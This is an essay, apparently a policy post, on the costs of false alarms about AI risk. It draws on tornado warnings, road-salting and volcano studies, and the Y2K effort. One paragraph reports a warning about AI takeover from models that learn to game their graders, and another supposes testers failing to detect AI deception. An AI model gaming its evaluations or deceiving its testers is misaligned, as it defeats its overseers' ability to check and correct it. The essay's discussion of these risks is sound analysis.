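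The order against Anthropic never went through a process like that. It was aimed at foreigners, but Americans lost access to the models too, apparently because it took effect before anyone had worked out how to apply it. In a statement quoted in AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), the company said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a "transparent, fair, clear" process set out in law. Anthropic had an obvious interest in criticising the order, but its complaint about the procedure is reasonable.

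The case for acting early is therefore much stronger for procedures than for technical limits. The 40-bit limit on encryption keys made less and less sense as computers got faster, and a limit on the size or abilities of AI models could become outdated in the same way. Lawmakers would not need to predict the technology to settle who can order a withdrawal, what evidence they need, when they must publish their reasons and how a company can appeal. Such a law would cost little if no one used it. If AI progress were discontinuous and officials had only weeks to act, they would already have lawful powers and would be less likely to improvise broader ones.

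## What warnings cost when the disaster does not come

A public warning requires no legislation and very little money. Its main downside is that if no disaster follows, people may be less willing to heed the next warning, even from someone who had nothing to do with the first. A scientist with good evidence of danger in 2035 might be doubted because people remember the warnings of 2023.

### The warnings of 2023 and the reaction

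In March 2023, an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI models. In May, hundreds of scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who shared their concern, worried that the campaign had succeeded too soon.

Ó hÉigeartaigh thought that AI capable of threatening humanity was most likely more than ten years away. If so, by 2028 the public would have had years of useful AI and some familiar harms but no catastrophe, and the alarm of 2023 would look "a bit silly". Political leaders who had already been embarrassed once would be harder to persuade, just as the most dangerous period was starting. He still wanted people to raise concerns, because he thought the work might take decades, but he wanted them to say openly that nobody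 knew when such AI would arrive and that it could well be more than a decade away. He also urged them to work with researchers who studied AI's present harms, since those researchers would probably look right in five years' time.

One reader replied that even if transformative AI was 20 or 30 years away, AI would still be doing impressive things in 2033, so few people would think the warnings had been foolish. Ó hÉigeartaigh called this a strong counter-argument. Another reader doubted it, arguing that impressive AI would mostly be useful, and that people who benefited from it without seeing any large disaster would conclude that the "doomers" had tried to hold back something wonderful.

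The backlash against AI warnings came before 2028, prompted by one disappointing product rather than a missed deadline. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, after its chief executive said the model felt like an expert with a PhD in every subject. It did well on benchmarks, but bugs and a mishandled launch disappointed many users. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* quotes David Sacks, the Trump administration's AI adviser, as saying that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, said the idea of imminent human-level AI was "now effectively proven wrong".

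Most of the safety researchers interviewed for the article had moved their forecasts slightly later, but none of the prominent ones it quotes had changed their minds about the danger. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said the case "isn't about imminence". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, pointed out that experts had once thought human-level AI was many decades away and now mostly expected it within 20 years.

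Events in 2026 then undermined the critics. In October the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd himself had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, and models reached 94% by September. Even the administration that had dismissed the doomers restricted two Anthropic models in June because of what hackers might do with them.

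So far, the first reader's prediction has been more accurate than the second's, since visible progress revived the concern in about a year. But Todd's scores measure how fast AI improved and how much money it made. They don't show that AI will cause a catastrophe, and they come from a period of very fast progress. If capabilities had advanced slowly after GPT-5, Sacks and Krishnan would have kept looking right for years, and Ó hÉigeartaigh worries about a future like that.

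### What counts as a false alarm about AI?

People who accuse AI safety advocates of crying wolf often point to statements that did not predict disaster by a particular date. Neither the letter nor the statement of 2023 gave a date. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said in 2023 that AI could become smarter than people in 5 to 20 years, so his forecast can't be proved wrong until 2043. When OpenAI delayed the full release of its model GPT-2 in 2019, it mainly feared misuse such as disinformation.

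Some policy proposals look more like false alarms. In 2023 The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI policy, recommended strict duties for models trained with as few as 10²³ computing operations, arguing that such models might pose an existential risk if seriously misaligned. Meta had already published a model above that level, and no catastrophe followed. Even a reasonable precaution can damage its supporters' credibility when the models it covers turn out to be ordinary.

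Warnings can also do harm when people believe them. Cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that predictions of imminent human-level AI gave AI companies free publicity and persuaded the White House that language models were vital to the nation. In his account, this made the companies richer and the government more determined to control the technology and use it in war. Marcus wants society to work much harder on AI safety, and he too fears that people will ignore warnings when human-level AI does arrive because earlier ones were wrong.

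It is hard to tell how much of this the warnings caused, because companies also generated plenty of publicity themselves and customers were paying for the products. Marcus also wrote in 2025 that he could hardly find a field where language models truly acted without human intervention, a claim that METR's time horizons have since made much harder to defend. But he identifies a cost that people who warn tend to overlook, which is that telling a government a technology will decide the fate of the world may make it want that technology sooner.

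### How likely should a disaster be before someone warns of it?

Katja Grace, who has run large surveys of AI researchers, thinks people worry too much about false alarms. On her blog, worldspiritsockpuppet, she argues that if a wolf attack is a hundred times worse than a false alarm, it is worth accepting up to 99 false alarms to stop one attack. Warnings are usually about unlikely events, so we should expect most of those events not to happen, even when the warnings are justified.

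Her figure assumes that villagers respond to the hundredth alarm as readily as to the first. To drop that assumption, let p be the probability of the disaster, C the cost of responding to a warning, and L the loss that a full response would avoid. Only a share r of that loss is actually avoided, because some people ignore the warning or respond badly. If the disaster doesn't come, the warning also has a credibility cost, k. Warning is then worthwhile when

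p × r × L > C + (1 − p) × k

or, rearranged, when

p > (C + k) / (rL + k)

Suppose C is 1, L is 100 and r is 0.8. These numbers are invented, like those in the next table.

| Credibility cost, k | Lowest probability that justifies a warning | False alarms per disaster at that probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25% | 79 |
| 1 | 2.5% | about 40 |
| 5 | 7.1% | about 13 |
| 20 | 21% | about 4 |

A credibility loss of 5 is only a twentieth of the loss from the disaster, but it makes the threshold more than five times as high. The case for frequent warnings therefore depends heavily on the credibility loss, k, which Grace's figure leaves out.

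When a false alarm damages credibility, people respond less to later warnings, so we can estimate the expected loss, k, from the size of that reduction. Suppose a similar danger has a 50% chance of arising later, and one false alarm cuts the response to it from 0.8 to 0.7. Then k is 0.5 × 0.1 × 100 = 5. If the false alarm cuts the response only to 0.79, k is 0.5 and the threshold is about 1.9%.

This also limits the common argument that a disaster as large as extinction justifies a warning at almost any probability. A larger disaster strengthens the reason to warn, but it also makes a false alarm more harmful, because people's willingness to respond later is worth more. If L rises from 100 to 10,000 in the example, k rises from 5 to 500, and the threshold falls only from 7.1% to 5.9%.

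If no similar danger ever comes, k is close to zero, since nobody needs the lost credibility. The warning could still do some harm if people also stopped listening to scientists about pandemics or the climate. So the worst case for someone who warns early is the one Ó hÉigeartaigh described, in which AI progress is gradual and AI becomes dangerous after a long quiet period.

Staying silent can damage credibility too. Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015) found in *False Alarms and Missed Events* that both false alarms and missed tornadoes reduced trust in the US National Weather Service and people's stated willingness to respond to future warnings. If a miss causes a credibility loss m, the denominator becomes rL + k + m. With k at 5 and m at 20, the threshold falls from 7.1% to 5.7%.

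### Tornado warnings

Tornado warnings provide the best evidence on the size of k outside a laboratory, because forecasters issue many of them and about three quarters are false alarms. This share, called the false alarm ratio, differs from place to place.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared the false alarm ratio, the share of warnings not followed by a tornado, with deaths and injuries from American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. With other measured factors held constant, tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more where the ratio was one standard deviation higher. This is a large effect, but Simmons and Sutter did not observe how people responded to warnings. Places with many false alarms may also differ in ways that make tornadoes deadlier and that the regression did not include.

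*Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) reports telephone interviews with 804 people, conducted within about a month of 17 severe-weather events between 2008 and 2010. For each ten-point rise in a county's false alarm ratio, the odds that someone took any protective action fell by about 18%, and the odds that they sheltered instead of doing nothing fell by nearly 40%.

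People hardly seemed to notice the false alarms that were apparently changing their behaviour. Nearly two thirds rated false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, though in most areas more than half of warnings were false alarms. The actual share of false alarms did not predict these ratings once other factors were included, and the ratings did not predict who took action.

Trainor and colleagues urge "significant caution", with good reason. Only 11% of the people they tried to reach by telephone took part, and 31% of the respondents were over 65, compared with 13% of the counties' residents. Everyone in a county also shared the same false alarm ratio, so there were at most 17 different ratios to compare, regardless of the number of respondents. Two of the 17 events were themselves false alarms, and the ratios included the year of the event. People in those two counties had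 less reason to shelter because no tornado came, and the same false alarm raised their county's ratio, which alone could produce part of the effect.

*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) did not find that false alarms made people less likely to act on warnings. It used four online surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States and matched respondents to their counties' warning records over the previous five years. The share of warnings that were false alarms averaged about 87%, but respondents' guesses averaged 39% and had almost no correlation with the actual share. The actual share did not predict whether people said they had acted on a past warning. People who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to say they had acted. Their odds of saying so were about 8% higher for every ten percentage points in their guess.

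Most respondents did not resent false alarms. When the disaster did not happen, they reported more relief and gratitude but not more anger, and 58% said a false alarm would make them more likely to listen next time. But 44% also said they would be more critical of future warnings, and people may not respond to a real warning the way they say they would in a survey.

### Why the tornado studies conflict

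The three studies measured different things. Simmons and Sutter counted casualties, Trainor and colleagues asked about a recent event, and Lim and colleagues relied on older memories and imagined reactions. False alarms were also so common in the south-eastern counties that the surveys mostly compared people who had many with people who had even more. About 30% of respondents lived in counties where every tornado warning in five years had been false, and another false alarm may make little difference to people used to them.

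Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the two sets of interviews. For each ten-point rise in the ratio, the odds of acting fell by 18% in the telephone interviews, while the largest declines within the usual margins of error in the online surveys are about 3% and 6%. Either false alarms affect behaviour differently in different places, or the method of at least one study produced a misleading result. The telephone interviews have the better measure of behaviour, but the online surveys cover many more counties, so neither result should replace the other.

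After a tornado in Joplin, Missouri, killed 158 people in 2011, the National Weather Service concluded that frequent sirens had made many residents complacent, and forecasters acted on that concern. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that the false alarm ratio then fell from 73% to 70% by 2015, while the share of tornadoes that forecasters detected in advance fell from 75% to 58%. An emergency manager told the newspaper that not all the missed storms were a cause for concern, and that the weakest tornadoes were the hardest to detect. Still, a 17-point drop in detection was a large loss for a three-point drop in false alarms. Simmons and Sutter estimated that false alarms and longer notice had about equal effects on casualties, and concluded that the service could not save lives by trading one for the other.

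### Salting roads in a laboratory

An experiment can change the number of false alarms while keeping everything else the same. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) asked students to decide whether a company should salt roads on each of 60 nights. Salting cost $1,000 a night, and failing to salt before a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20%. Most students received advice from a computer program, which recommended salting when the chance of freezing exceeded 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the group.

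LeClerc's doctoral dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), reports results for the 354 students in the analysis. A compliance score of 1 means the advice made no difference compared with students who had none.

| Program's threshold | Recommendations to salt | False alarms | Freezing nights missed, out of 18 | Compliance | Trust, from 1 to 6 | Expected cost per night |
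|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 0 | 1.05 | 2.33 | $1,056 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 2 | 1.16 | 2.63 | $1,019 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 6 | 1.17 | 2.74 | $1,012 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 11 | 1.00 | 2.76 | $1,020 |

Too many warnings reduced compliance. Students whose program recommended salting at a 10% threshold followed its advice less and made worse decisions than those with a 20% threshold. With a 40% threshold, the program gave very few warnings and missed 11 of the 18 freezing nights. Its advice had no effect on average, although students still said they trusted it. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) reports that LeClerc and Joslyn described the false alarm effect as moderate.

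Telling students the probability of freezing worked better than reducing false alarms. At the 20% threshold, giving the probability raised compliance from 1.11 to 1.20 and cut the expected cost from about $1,050 a night to $991. Raising the threshold to 30% to reduce false alarms, without giving a probability, made no statistically significant difference to compliance or expected cost.

These results allow a rough estimate of k. The 10% threshold produced nine more false alarms than the 20% threshold, and compliance was about 9% lower, or about 1% per false alarm. In the earlier example, a 1% fall would cut the response from 0.8 to 0.792, which gives a k of 0.4 and a threshold of 1.7%. The telephone interviews give similar estimates. In a county with ten warnings, seven of them false, one more false alarm would give a k of about 0.4 counting any protective action, or 1.1 counting only sheltering.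 On this evidence, false alarms in a system that issues many warnings reduce credibility somewhat, but far too little to justify waiting until a disaster is likely before issuing a warning.

### Evacuating volcanoes

A false alarm does much more harm when thousands of people have to leave home. In 1976 the French authorities evacuated more than 70,000 people from the area around La Soufrière, a volcano on the Caribbean island of Guadeloupe. Scientists argued in public about whether the evacuation was necessary. Residents stayed away for months, and the major eruption that officials feared did not come.

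Officials who are too afraid of a false alarm can do far more damage than a false alarm would. In 1985, mudflows from the Colombian volcano Nevado del Ruiz buried the town of Armero and killed more than 20,000 people. The volcanologist Barry Voight concluded that the authorities had been unwilling to accept the economic and political harm of an early evacuation or a false alarm.

Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues calculated how past eruptions would have turned out if officials had acted on computer forecasts (*Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts to balance false alarms*, 2026). At four volcanoes, the forecasts would have reduced total losses by about 36% to 90%. The largest reduction was at Ontake in Japan, where 63 people died in 2014. To warn of one eruption there, officials would have had to close the summit trails for 40 false alarms.

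That is probably far more false alarms than the public would expect from a good forecaster, but closing a trail is cheap. For the Whakaari volcano in New Zealand, Ardid and colleagues assumed that a false alarm costs $500,000 and that a missed eruption has a 20% chance of causing a $20 million loss. An average miss therefore costs $4 million, eight times as much as a false alarm.

The model includes short-term disruption but not lost trust, so it is close to the case where k is zero. Ardid and colleagues accept that repeated alerts may erode compliance, and they support lower warning thresholds only if officials can maintain compliance. Their results for Ruapehu, another New Zealand volcano, show how difficult that could be. Towards the end of the period they studied, precautions had cost more than doing nothing, because there had been no dangerous eruption for years. A taxpayer looking at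 the accounts then would have thought the forecasts a waste, even though they paid off in the long run on the model's assumptions.

### Are warnings about AI different?

A tornado warning expires within about an hour, and everyone can then see whether there was a tornado, but warnings about AI have no agreed expiry. Sacks thought GPT-5 had settled whether such warnings were right in 2025, while Hinton's range runs to 2043. People can therefore stop believing an AI warning long before it has been wrong, or still believe it long after most others would have given up on it.

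AI warnings are also rarer than tornado warnings. One more tornado warning changes a county's false alarm ratio very little, because residents already have years of experience with them. There are only two or three well-known warnings about superintelligence, so a single failure could reduce the response by 10% or more. This suggests a k nearer to 5 than to 0.4, although nobody has measured it. Tornado researchers also study households deciding whether to take shelter, while AI warnings need a response mainly from legislators, officials and company executives, who may remember being embarrassed for longer than a family remembers taking shelter unnecessarily.

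Many of the warnings and many of the denials come from people with a stake in AI. Some of the executives who signed the 2023 statement were selling the technology they warned about, and Sacks and Krishnan had both been technology investors. When Trainor and colleagues asked people what a false alarm was, 41% described a reasonable warning that did not come true, but 35% described one made without good cause, and a few accused forecasters of lying. Listeners who already think a company attracts investors by exaggerating its models' power will see one failed warning as confirmation.

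That suspicion is reasonable, but a stake in the outcome does not make a forecast wrong. Superforecasters had much less money at stake than company leaders and still missed by more in Todd's scoring. Outside checks such as METR's are useful because listeners don't have to rely on the company's word.

A successful warning may also look false afterwards, because nobody can see the disaster it prevented. Many now remember the year 2000 computer problem as a fuss about nothing. If AI companies fixed a dangerous fault because of a warning, the public would see only that the warning came and the catastrophe didn't. Other warnings were more clearly false, such as those behind the American swine flu campaign of 1976, when the feared epidemic never arrived.

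The tornado and salting studies give AI safety advocates only limited reassurance. They show that people can tolerate many false alarms from a source they know, about a danger they have seen, when responding takes little money or effort. None of these conditions clearly holds for warnings about superintelligence. A government would probably forgive a false alarm that led it to pay for more testing, but if one led it to stop AI development for five years, the people who supported the stop could lose their careers.

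### Dates, probabilities and conditions

People who warn of a disaster can phrase the warning so that they lose less credibility if the disaster does not come. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, told an audience in Toronto that there was a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years. Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026) reports that the worry is about training that rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, so that they learn to game the grading.

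Christiano's warning gives a date but no probability. Suppose a listener is 50% confident that his judgment is sound, and would otherwise put the risk of a takeover in those three years at 1%. Three years without a takeover should lower that confidence to about 41% if Christiano meant a 30% risk, and to about 9% if he meant 90%. Unless he gives a number now, by late 2029 opponents will be able to read "high" as nearly certain, and his supporters will be able to read it as one in five.

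Grace wants people to settle such disputes by collecting forecasters' predictions and scoring them. That would be fairer than ridiculing anyone whose warning is not followed by disaster, but it would be slow for rare events. If a forecaster correctly puts twenty independent risks at 5% each, there is still a 36% chance that none of the disasters happens. And if a takeover killed everyone, nobody would be left to record that the warning was correct, so people can only ever observe extinction warnings that have not come true.

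Forecasters therefore also need to predict things that people can check before any catastrophe, as *AI 2027* did with its detailed timeline. *AI 2027* lost some credibility when progress in 2025 fell behind that timeline, but readers could also see how far off it was. Christiano's warning can be checked early in a similar way. If models trained in 2027 and 2028 game their graders less and less as they become more capable, that would count against his reasoning before the deadline.

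A conditional warning specifies the circumstances that would make a disaster likely enough to worry about, rather than a date. Someone could say that if AI systems do most of the work of training their successors, and testers still cannot reliably detect deception, there is a 20% chance of losing control within a year. If AI progress is gradual and these conditions aren't met until 2045, the warning will not have failed in the meantime. But a vague condition can protect a forecaster from ever being wrong, so the conditions have to be specific enough that a critic could tell when they had been met. The forecaster should expect to lose credibility if they are met and nothing happens.

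In the salting experiment, students followed advice more when it came with a probability. This is evidence against the objection, made by some campaigners, that careful, hedged language never produces urgent political action. Experimental economists have also found that the cry-wolf effect weakens a bare instruction to act more than it weakens a probability, and that a forecast with both keeps most of the benefits of each.

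The campaigners may be right when the risk is low. In earlier versions of the salting game, LeClerc found that when the chance of freezing was about 17% to 23%, students who saw the probability salted less often than those who saw only a temperature forecast. Salting was still worth the money at those odds, but a one-in-five chance apparently seemed too low to act on. A legislator who hears that an AI disaster has a 5% probability could react the same way, so the number needs to come with a recommendation and an estimate of what following it would cost. Asking for more testing in response to a 5% risk is much easier than asking for a halt to development.

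## The year 2000 computer problem

In the late 1990s, warnings about the year 2000 computer problem, also known as Y2K or the millennium bug, led governments and companies to spend hundreds of billions of dollars to stop computers from failing on 1 January 2000. Very little failed, and people still disagree about whether the spending prevented a disaster or there was never much of one to prevent. A government that prepared for a sudden jump in AI could face the same argument afterwards.

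### Two missing digits

Many programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so 1965 was 65 and 2000 would be 00. For someone born in 1965, a program that calculated ages by subtraction would give an age of 34 in 1999 (99 − 65) and minus 65 in 2000 (00 − 65). Programs would also sort 2000 before 1999, because 00 comes before 99.

In *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, Martyn Thomas (2017) traces the habit of storing years as two digits to the 1960s, when storage was expensive and data often had to fit on punched cards with 80 columns. Programmers expected their programs to be replaced long before 2000. Thomas led Deloitte's Y2K consulting in the 1990s, so he saw the work at first hand but also had a professional interest in it.

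Some programs failed before 2000 because they handled future dates. In the late 1980s, a stock system at the British retailer Marks & Spencer reportedly rejected tinned meat that would expire in 2000, because it read the date as 1900. About 10% of Visa's card machines could not accept cards that expired after 1999, and Visa asked banks to stop issuing such cards for a time.

Companies could find other faults by setting a clock forward. When Chrysler did this at a car plant in 1997, the security system shut down and wouldn't let anyone in or out. When a Swedish nuclear utility tried it at a reactor in 1998, the computers didn't recognise the date and shut the reactor down. Britain's Ministry of Defence found a fault that would have stopped its Rapier anti-aircraft missiles from firing.

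### How companies repaired their systems

Each organisation first had to list its computers, programs and equipment, and few had a complete list. Thomas once addressed 60 departmental IT directors from one large British group, and none was confident they could rebuild their department's key systems without introducing errors. Staff had changed programs without keeping records and had since left.

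Programmers then had to fix the dates. The most reliable method was to store all four digits of the year, but this meant changing every file and every connected program. A cheaper method, called windowing, kept two digits and added a rule for interpreting them. For example, a program might treat 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019, and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. Windowing only postponed the problem, and connected systems with different rules could read the same date differently.

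Testing took more work than the fixes. In *Reflection on Y2K*, Young (2000), who managed two Y2K projects, puts testing at 50% to 80% of the total effort, because staff also had to test systems that nobody had changed.

A company that had fixed its own computers still depended on its suppliers, so it asked them to certify that their products would work. By 1997, most audit firms had warned that they could not approve clients' accounts without such assurances. Suppliers' replies were often of little use, and the Cambridge security researcher Ross Anderson thought lawyers had written them to promise nothing. Organisations also planned for failures by preparing to work manually and keeping extra staff on duty over the New Year.

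### What it cost

*Y2K Aftermath* (2000), a report by the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, collects most of the well-known estimates. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which coordinated national efforts under United Nations auspices, gives another.

| Who made the estimate | What it covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| US Office of Management and Budget | US federal government | $8.34 billion |
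| US Commerce Department | US government and businesses | About $100 billion |
| International Data Corporation, a market research firm | United States | $134 billion |
| Gartner Group, a technology consultancy | United States | $150 billion to $225 billion |
| International Y2K Cooperation Center | Private organisations worldwide | $200 billion |
| International Data Corporation | World | $320 billion |
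| A *Newsweek* journalist | World | $500 billion |

Only the figure for the federal government comes from something close to a single set of accounts. Thomas warns that the global estimates are "not well evidenced", and Young recalls that companies with budgets organised by department could hardly track what the project cost them. Many organisations estimated the cost by multiplying their lines of code by a price per line. That price fell from $1 to $2 in 1996 to a few cents as automatic tools improved, so anyone who kept using the early price would have greatly overestimated the cost of later repairs.

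Even so, $100 billion was a little over 1% of one year's American GDP, and it was spent over about five years. Charles Jones has suggested spending at least 1% of GDP on AI safety every year, which would cost several times as much relative to the economy.

Some Y2K spending went on new systems that organisations would soon have bought anyway. According to the Senate committee, a large share of the spending was already in technology budgets, and the Commerce Department noted that some of it only brought later investments forward. If a company bought a $1 million accounting system in 1999 instead of 2002, paying three years early would cost it about $160,000 at 6% interest. Counting the full $1 million as a Y2K cost would therefore exaggerate the cost about sixfold.

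But Y2K also led people to replace things that worked. Thomas says suppliers and consultants often recommended replacement because it was more profitable than repair. Some suppliers refused to certify equipment they knew had never contained a clock.

### Why a quiet New Year proves so little

In a well-prepared country, 1 January 2000 should have been quiet whether the danger was serious and the repairs worked or the danger was exaggerated. The outcome there is therefore little help in deciding which explanation is right.

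As an invented example, suppose someone thinks the danger was equally likely to have been serious or exaggerated. A well-prepared country has a 90% chance of a quiet New Year if the danger was serious and a 99% chance if it was exaggerated. A quiet New Year there should lower the person's probability of serious danger only from 50% to about 48%.

A quiet New Year in an unprepared country is much more informative. If a serious danger would have left the country only a 20% chance of a quiet New Year, a quiet one should lower the probability that the danger was serious to about 17%. But the country may have benefited from repairs made elsewhere. If these raised its chance of a quiet New Year from 20% to 80%, the probability should fall only to about 45%. Much of the dispute over Y2K is about whether unprepared places were unprotected.

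### The faults that tests found

The faults at Chrysler and in the Rapier missiles show that some of the danger was real. But people remember and repeat the most striking cases, and a fault in a test would not always have caused a disaster. The Swedish reactor shut itself down when its computers malfunctioned, as a safe design should, though this would have meant lost electricity and money.

Microchips inside equipment such as lifts and power stations had caused the greatest fear, because nobody could easily inspect or reprogram them. In late 1998 and early 1999, forecasters expected 2% to 3% of these chips to fail. Analysis of tests in the last quarter of 1999 put the rate at 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower. The International Y2K Cooperation Center says that a "failure" in such equipment often meant that managers lacked some information but the service was not interrupted. The Center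 still concludes that many financial and business systems would have stopped completely without repairs.

*The Millennium Bug* (Anderson, 1999) reports one of the few broad surveys published before 2000. It covered Cambridge University's departments and colleges, which ran everything from catering to particle accelerators and treated patients at two hospitals. In 1998 Anderson had put the chance of serious national disruption at about 5%. After the survey, he concluded that none of the bugs found so far would have seriously harmed the university's operations, even if ignored until January. If an electronic door lock failed, for example, someone could fit a metal one in half an hour.

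This is strong evidence that small and medium-sized organisations had little to fear from their own systems, but weaker evidence that they would have been safe if nobody had done anything. Anderson also lists equipment, including medical scanners, that would have failed without software patches that the manufacturers had already supplied. The university also depended on the electricity supply, which other people had checked.

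### The failures that got through

Hundreds of faults appeared after midnight, most of them minor. A video shop in New York State charged a customer $91,250, as if a film had been kept for 100 years. A fault at a bank caused a one-day delay in $50 million of payments from Medicare, the American health programme for older people.

Some of the worst failures came from the repairs. A faulty fix left the Pentagon unable to process satellite intelligence for about two and a half hours, and for several days afterwards the Pentagon received very little data from five satellites. *A Tale of Two Thousands*, in Communications of the ACM, observes that many attempted fixes introduced new bugs. An Australian utility could no longer issue accurate bills after hastily installing a replacement system, and the state government had to rescue it.

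Other failures probably never became public. A survey before 2000 found that over 70% of companies had already had Y2K faults, and the public had heard about almost none of them. Thirty-two countries reported no incidents to the official international website, although reliable news services had reported problems in many of them. Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug* reports that Senator Bob Bennett, who chaired the Senate committee, said many people overseas were too embarrassed to talk about their problems. The unreported faults suggest that the bug was more common than it seemed at the time, but also that most organisations could cope with it.

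A much more serious fault affected nine British hospitals, where a computer system miscalculated pregnant women's dates of birth from January 2000. More than 150 women received wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome, and some in the high-risk group were told that they needed no further tests. Staff discovered the fault only after a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusual number of babies with the condition. Fixing a system only after it fails works well for a ticket machine, but it can do lasting harm if nobody notices the failure.

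### Countries and firms that prepared little

Italy was the best-known case of late preparation. Its official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and its head later estimated that only 15% of Italians knew what the millennium bug was. A British group, Taskforce 2000, advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around New Year. Yet Italy had no serious disruption. Schools and small firms that had done little to prepare also reopened in January with few problems.

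In *The Y2K scare* (2005), the Australian economist John Quiggin uses these cases to argue that most of the money spent specifically on Y2K was wasted. He accepts that the most critical systems needed a vigorous repair effort. For nearly everything else, he thinks organisations should have followed their usual practice of fixing software bugs when they appeared.

Defenders of the repair effort reply that Italy's spending was not so low. The International Y2K Cooperation Center divided each country's Y2K spending in 1999 by its number of telephone lines, a rough measure of its number of computers. The United States spent about $195 per line and Italy $97. But this comparison leaves out earlier years, when American companies did much of their work. The International Data Corporation's estimate of $134 billion for the whole American effort comes to nearly $780 per line. If that figure is comparable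 to the Center's and Italy spent little before 1999, the United States spent about eight times as much per line as Italy.

A better reply is that late starters benefited from work others had already done. By 1999, manufacturers had corrected shared products, early starters had learned which kinds of equipment were at risk, and programmers had much better tools. International companies repaired their own facilities in less prepared countries and pressed local suppliers to do the same. The Senate committee also thinks outsiders underestimated how much work these countries did in the last two months of 1999.

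Quiggin answers that this doesn't fit the original warnings. Governments had told organisations to check huge numbers of individual devices, and nobody in America could have checked the devices in a Milan factory. He also asks why Australia shouldn't have relied on others if Italy could.

His question is a good criticism of Australia's policy but not of the worldwide effort. If every country had waited for the others, there would have been no patches or tools to share, and banks in the most computerised countries had the strongest reason to find the faults first. By early 1999, however, a small firm or a school could have learned from others' results and left most of its equipment alone.

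### How much was wasted?

Quiggin and Anderson deserve extra credit for publishing their doubts before 1 January 2000. Quiggin pointed out in 1999 that many organisations, some of them badly prepared, had already begun their 2000 financial year without serious trouble. Gartner had predicted that about a third of failures would happen during 1999. Because no failures of critical systems had been reported that year, Quiggin thought the best forecast for 2000 was also zero. This reasoning was sound for accounting software, but less so for control systems that used only the current date and so had not yet had to handle dates in 2000.

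Organisations still checked everything, which Quiggin attributes to how blame would be assigned. A manager who ignored the bug could expect a lawsuit if something failed, especially in the United States. One who spent too much could say that the lack of problems showed the repairs had worked. Society would have benefited from more scepticism, but a sceptic who turned out to be wrong would have faced the consequences personally.

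Poor information sharing also wasted money. Britain's Medical Devices Agency refused to set up a clearing house for test results because it could not verify the results for every model. Hundreds of hospitals then had to write to the same manufacturers with the same questions.

No government carried out a serious study of how much of the money was well spent. Leon Kappelman, a professor of information systems who had served on Y2K committees, told Slate that 80% to 90% of it was well spent, but he was guessing. If he is right, about $10 billion to $20 billion of the $100 billion that the Commerce Department estimated was spent in the United States was wasted. If Quiggin is right that most of the money was wasted, the figure is over $50 billion.

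Only this waste should count as regret, because the best alternative was a cheaper repair programme. People who call all the spending unnecessary are comparing it with doing nothing, which would have left banks and payroll offices with programs that didn't work. The evidence supports spending heavily on bank and payroll systems and on shared products, and checking everything else much less.

Governments could have estimated the waste much more accurately. An agency could have kept unrepaired copies of a random sample of its programs, run them in a laboratory with the clock set to 2000, and worked out what each failure would have cost. The test would have missed some interactions between systems, but it would have shown roughly what the repairs prevented. By the time people began to argue about the waste, most agencies had closed their Y2K programmes and had little reason to look for evidence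 that they had overspent.

### Lasting gains

Y2K preparation gave many organisations their first full inventory of computers and software. Before then, even the US Defense Department didn't know how many critical systems it had. Companies also learned which suppliers they depended on and documented how their older programs worked.

Contingency plans revealed problems that had nothing to do with dates. In an oral history from Columbia Engineering, a hospital employee in Oregon describes a rehearsal for a power cut. Ten minutes in, staff learned that the hospital's new MRI scanners were not properly connected to the backup generators, and they had about 15 minutes to restore main power before the magnets would start to melt. Some experts also credit Y2K preparations with helping to keep New York's communications working after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

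These gains reduce the net cost but do not justify the whole programme. A hospital, for example, can test its generators without checking the date on every fax machine. Quiggin suggests that more scepticism about Y2K would have moved some of the money into general disaster preparation. The programme also created new risks, because companies had hurriedly given many outside contractors access to their systems.

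### How Y2K came to look like a hoax

The reaction began within hours. Scientific American's *Y2What?* describes disillusioned visitors to survivalist websites asking how "media hype" had fooled them. Officials replied that they had averted the problem, but they could not point to a visible disaster. Young complained that the workers would have received "all blame" if they had failed but got no glory for succeeding.

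Opponents of other precautions soon used the episode in their arguments. Quiggin (2009), in *An echo of Y2K*, recalls that most self-described climate sceptics went along with the alarm before the rollover, then made Y2K a regular part of their case as soon as the rollover had passed. Phillimore and Davison (2002), in *A precautionary tale*, note that companies and governments that championed precaution against the bug routinely opposed it on environmental issues. According to The Conversation, opponents of vaccination also cite Y2K as a reason to distrust experts.

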